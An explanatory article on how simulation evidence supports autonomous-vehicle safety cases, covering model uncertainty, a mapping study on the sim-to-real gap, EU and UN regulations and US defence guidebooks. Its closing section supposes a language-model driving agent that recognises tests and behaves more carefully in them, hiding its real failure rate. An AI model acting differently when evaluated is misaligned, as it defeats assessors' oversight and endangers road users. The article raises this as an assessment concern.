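Before a driverless vehicle goes on sale, someone outside the development team usually has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Developers often present it in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing on new UN rules by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

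A safety argument based on simulation needs a claim about the real vehicle, test results that support the claim, the modeling assumptions that connect the results to the claim, and evidence for those assumptions. The evidence for the assumptions is the easiest part to leave out, because a simulator runs normally even when its assumptions are false.

### One claim, with and without model uncertainty

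Suppose the company in the three-state example must show that at most 10% of 50-step runs fail. Its engineers run the model a million times with a = 0.02 and b = 0.1. About 9.2% of the runs fail, and the 95% upper bound is just below 9.3%, so they claim the vehicle meets the limit.

An assessor checks where b came from and finds that it rests on 100 recorded spells of degraded perception. With the ranges for a and b that the vehicle records support, the failure probability could be as high as 20%. The assessor then asks about the assumption that degraded perception never lasts longer than one step. Even if none of the 100 spells lasted longer, the rule for clean samples allows a probability of about 3% that a spell continues, which raises the upper bound on the failure probability to about 21%. Confidence in the claim falls from 95% to 90%, because the 3% limit adds its own 5% risk of error.

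| Part of the safety case | Original version | Version with model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 10% of runs fail | At most 21% of runs fail, with 90% confidence |
| Results | A million simulated runs | Worst-case calculation from the vehicle records |
| Assumptions | a and b are exactly right, and spells last one step | The records match the vehicle's present software and roads, and it never fails straight from normal operation |
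| Evidence for the assumptions | None | Driving logs and an analysis of the vehicle's design |

The vehicle may well meet the 10% limit, but the evidence no longer shows that it does. More simulation wouldn't help.

Some of the remaining assumptions need evidence other than counts. The driving logs alone can't rule out a sudden failure from normal operation, so the engineers would have to argue from the vehicle's design, for example that a second computer takes over if the first one stops.

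Writing the assumptions down also helps when something changes. If the company retrains its perception software, the old records may provide little information about b, although its data on the local weather remain useful. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend keeping records that link each claim to the comparisons behind it, so that developers can repeat only the tests that a change affects.

### What researchers measure

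The October 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows what evidence researchers usually offer for driving simulators. Their search of Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research, returned 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards. They kept the 235 that measure or reduce a difference between simulation and reality that matters for testing. Just over half of these compare simulated results directly with matching real ones. Of the 235, 179 (76%) propose a way to reduce the difference, but 15 of those give no substantive evaluation of whether it works.

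The study groups the measurements that bear on the reality gap into four families.

| What the studies compare | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |

Of the 61 studies that report measurements from more than one family, nine cover at least three families, and three of those nine cover all four. The safety outcomes are mostly collision rates. Only eight studies report how often tests pass or how often the driving system disengages, although an assessor usually has to rely on a pass or a fail.

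These publication counts don't measure how well any method works. The search also left out industrial reports, and manufacturers may have better evidence that they haven't published. Outsiders would find much of the published work hard to check, because 80% of the studies report no public code, data or other material.

### Why realism is not enough

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a discrepancy between the simulator and reality may change what the driving system does, which may in turn change whether it passes the test. Each step needs its own evidence. More realistic images may not change the system's behaviour or the test result, but a small timing error can reverse the result when the car only just stops in time.

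Suppose the real brakes respond 0.1 seconds later than the simulated ones. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres in that time. If the simulated car stops ten metres before a pedestrian, the real car also stops in time, but if it stops only one metre before, the real car hits the pedestrian, even if the simulated street looks realistic.

If engineers know only that the delay could be up to 0.1 seconds, they should treat any pass with a margin below 1.4 metres as unresolved. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using such cases to decide where to take further measurements or run physical tests.

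Overall agreement between simulated and physical verdicts can also mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test cases fail physically. A simulator that passed every case would agree with the physical verdict 98% of the time and miss every failure. One that caught 15 of the 20 failures and raised 30 false alarms would agree only 96.5% of the time, but it would be far more useful for safety. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for sets of paired tests that report false passes and false alarms separately and distinguish routine cases from those close to the limit.

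Even good agreement between a simulation and physical tests applies only to what the comparison included. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, lets manufacturers use idealised perception in parts of its virtual testing, and checks the simulation against physical tests. This is reasonable for judging how a car brakes once it has detected an obstacle, but it isn't evidence that the car will detect the obstacle in heavy rain.

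### What EU law requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation, but approval can't rest on it alone. The approval authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, as far as they are relevant to where the vehicle will operate. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout for these tests.

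The regulation also requires an assessment of the simulator itself, based on five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulator can do and what risks come with using it
- accuracy, meaning how well it reproduces the data it is supposed to match
- correctness, meaning how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, meaning what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose, meaning how well it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions.

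The evidence covers how the simulator and its versions are managed, the team's expertise, the description of the model, where its data came from, and the results of verification, validation and uncertainty characterisation. The simulator counts as credible if the quality in these areas meets the required level. The assessment also defines the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulator. These limits matter because a simulator may be accurate enough for braking on dry roads but useless for fog.

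The required physical tests can expose a badly wrong simulator, but they can't establish a low failure rate. The regulation lists 14 collision-avoidance scenarios. If an authority ran each one five times and saw no failures in the 70 runs, the average failure probability across the scenarios could still be as high as 4.2%, at 95% confidence. For any single scenario, it could be as high as 45%.

Simulation evidence may soon matter for many more vehicles. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical requirements that prepare for lifting this limit, starting with vehicles that park themselves. It leaves the rules on simulator credibility unchanged.

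### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules are set out in two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules).

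Both are built around a safety case and the manufacturer's safety management system. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the framework requires credible test methods, including simulation and track tests. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and in-use monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

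An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote called for manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Assessors could start from the list of limitations, though it could include only those the manufacturer knows about.

Adoption hasn't settled how authorities will apply the rules. A draft guidance document covering simulation credibility and safety cases was due for further discussion at a UNECE meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some countries also have to update their laws, and Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards only in the coming years. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules begin an evolving framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

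### The US defence guidebooks

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), a reference for test engineers and project managers, recommends practices but doesn't prescribe a standard method. According to the guidebook, military testers commonly use simulation when a live test of a complete capability would be unsafe, infeasible or too expensive, which are also the cases where physical data for checking the simulator are hardest to get.

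This guidebook gives far more statistical detail than the general principles in the EU regulation. It covers ways to compare simulated with physical data, carry uncertainty about a model's inputs through to its results, and account for uncertainty about the model's form. One of its tools is the probability box, a pair of curves that enclose all the probability distributions an engineer considers possible. The spread of each distribution represents aleatory uncertainty. The space between the curves represents epistemic uncertainty, so an assessor can see how much of the uncertainty better data could remove.

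A second guidebook, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends using assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases), running extensive simulations and quantifying risks. It warns that if testers don't know how software works internally, it may perform unpredictably in scenarios they haven't tried. It also points out that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. Like the first guidebook, it is advisory.

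### Numbers or judgement

The EU regulation comes closer than the US guidebooks to requiring a numerical statement of model uncertainty. The guidebooks explain or recommend calculations but do not require them. The regulation makes uncertainty characterisation part of the assessment, and engineers usually characterise uncertainty with a range or a distribution. Its general principles don't say how large the uncertainty may be, so the authority has to judge whether the simulator is good enough. The UN rules, as Sidley notes, set no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach, which leaves much of the judgement to assessors.

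There are good reasons not to set one error limit for every simulator. A half-metre position error hardly matters when a car passes a building ten metres away, but it matters a lot when the car squeezes past a cyclist. Without a common limit, however, two authorities could reach different decisions from the same evidence, and a manufacturer may not know beforehand how much evidence it needs.

Under the EU regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A manufacturer that uses simulation to show that its vehicle meets this standard needs an estimate of the vehicle's risk and some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose the human rate is 10 injuries per million trips and the simulator predicts 6. If the true rate could be twice the prediction, the vehicle may be worse than a human driver, and an assessor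 who sees only the prediction would not know this.

### The case for relying more on simulation

Simulation is often the only practical way to test dangerous situations in large numbers. Developers can simulate a near-collision with a child thousands of times, vary the lighting or the speed, and repeat the tests after a software update. Nobody could do this on a road, and a track allows only a few runs a day. People who favour more simulation can reasonably argue that a large simulation campaign should count for at least as much as a handful of track runs, provided that paired tests have measured the simulator's error.

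The opposing argument is that simulated runs share the same mistakes, so a million passes are not a million independent pieces of evidence. The manufacturer often builds both the vehicle and the simulator, and may have tuned both on the same data. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation data separate from training and calibration data. Nobody can simulate a hazard that nobody has thought of, but ordinary driving sometimes reveals one.

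More simulation is most useful for finding failures and for comparing two versions of the software, since many of the simulator's errors affect both versions in similar ways. It is much less useful for showing that fatal failures are extremely rare, unless the physical evidence for the simulator grows as well. Requiring a fixed share of physical tests would not account for this difference. Assessors would do better to ask for more physical evidence where a false pass would be most harmful and the simulator's assumptions have the least support.

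### Systems that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. An agent built on a language model might act more carefully if it recognised a test. Suppose it fails in 2% of real runs but recognises 90% of simulated runs and never fails in those. The simulated failure rate would then be 0.2%, even if the simulator reproduced the road perfectly. Paired tests might not reveal the problem, because the agent could also recognise a test track, and the two sets of results would then agree. Assessors would have to compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. There is little driving research to build on, since only three of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed test agents that reason with a language model or another foundation model.
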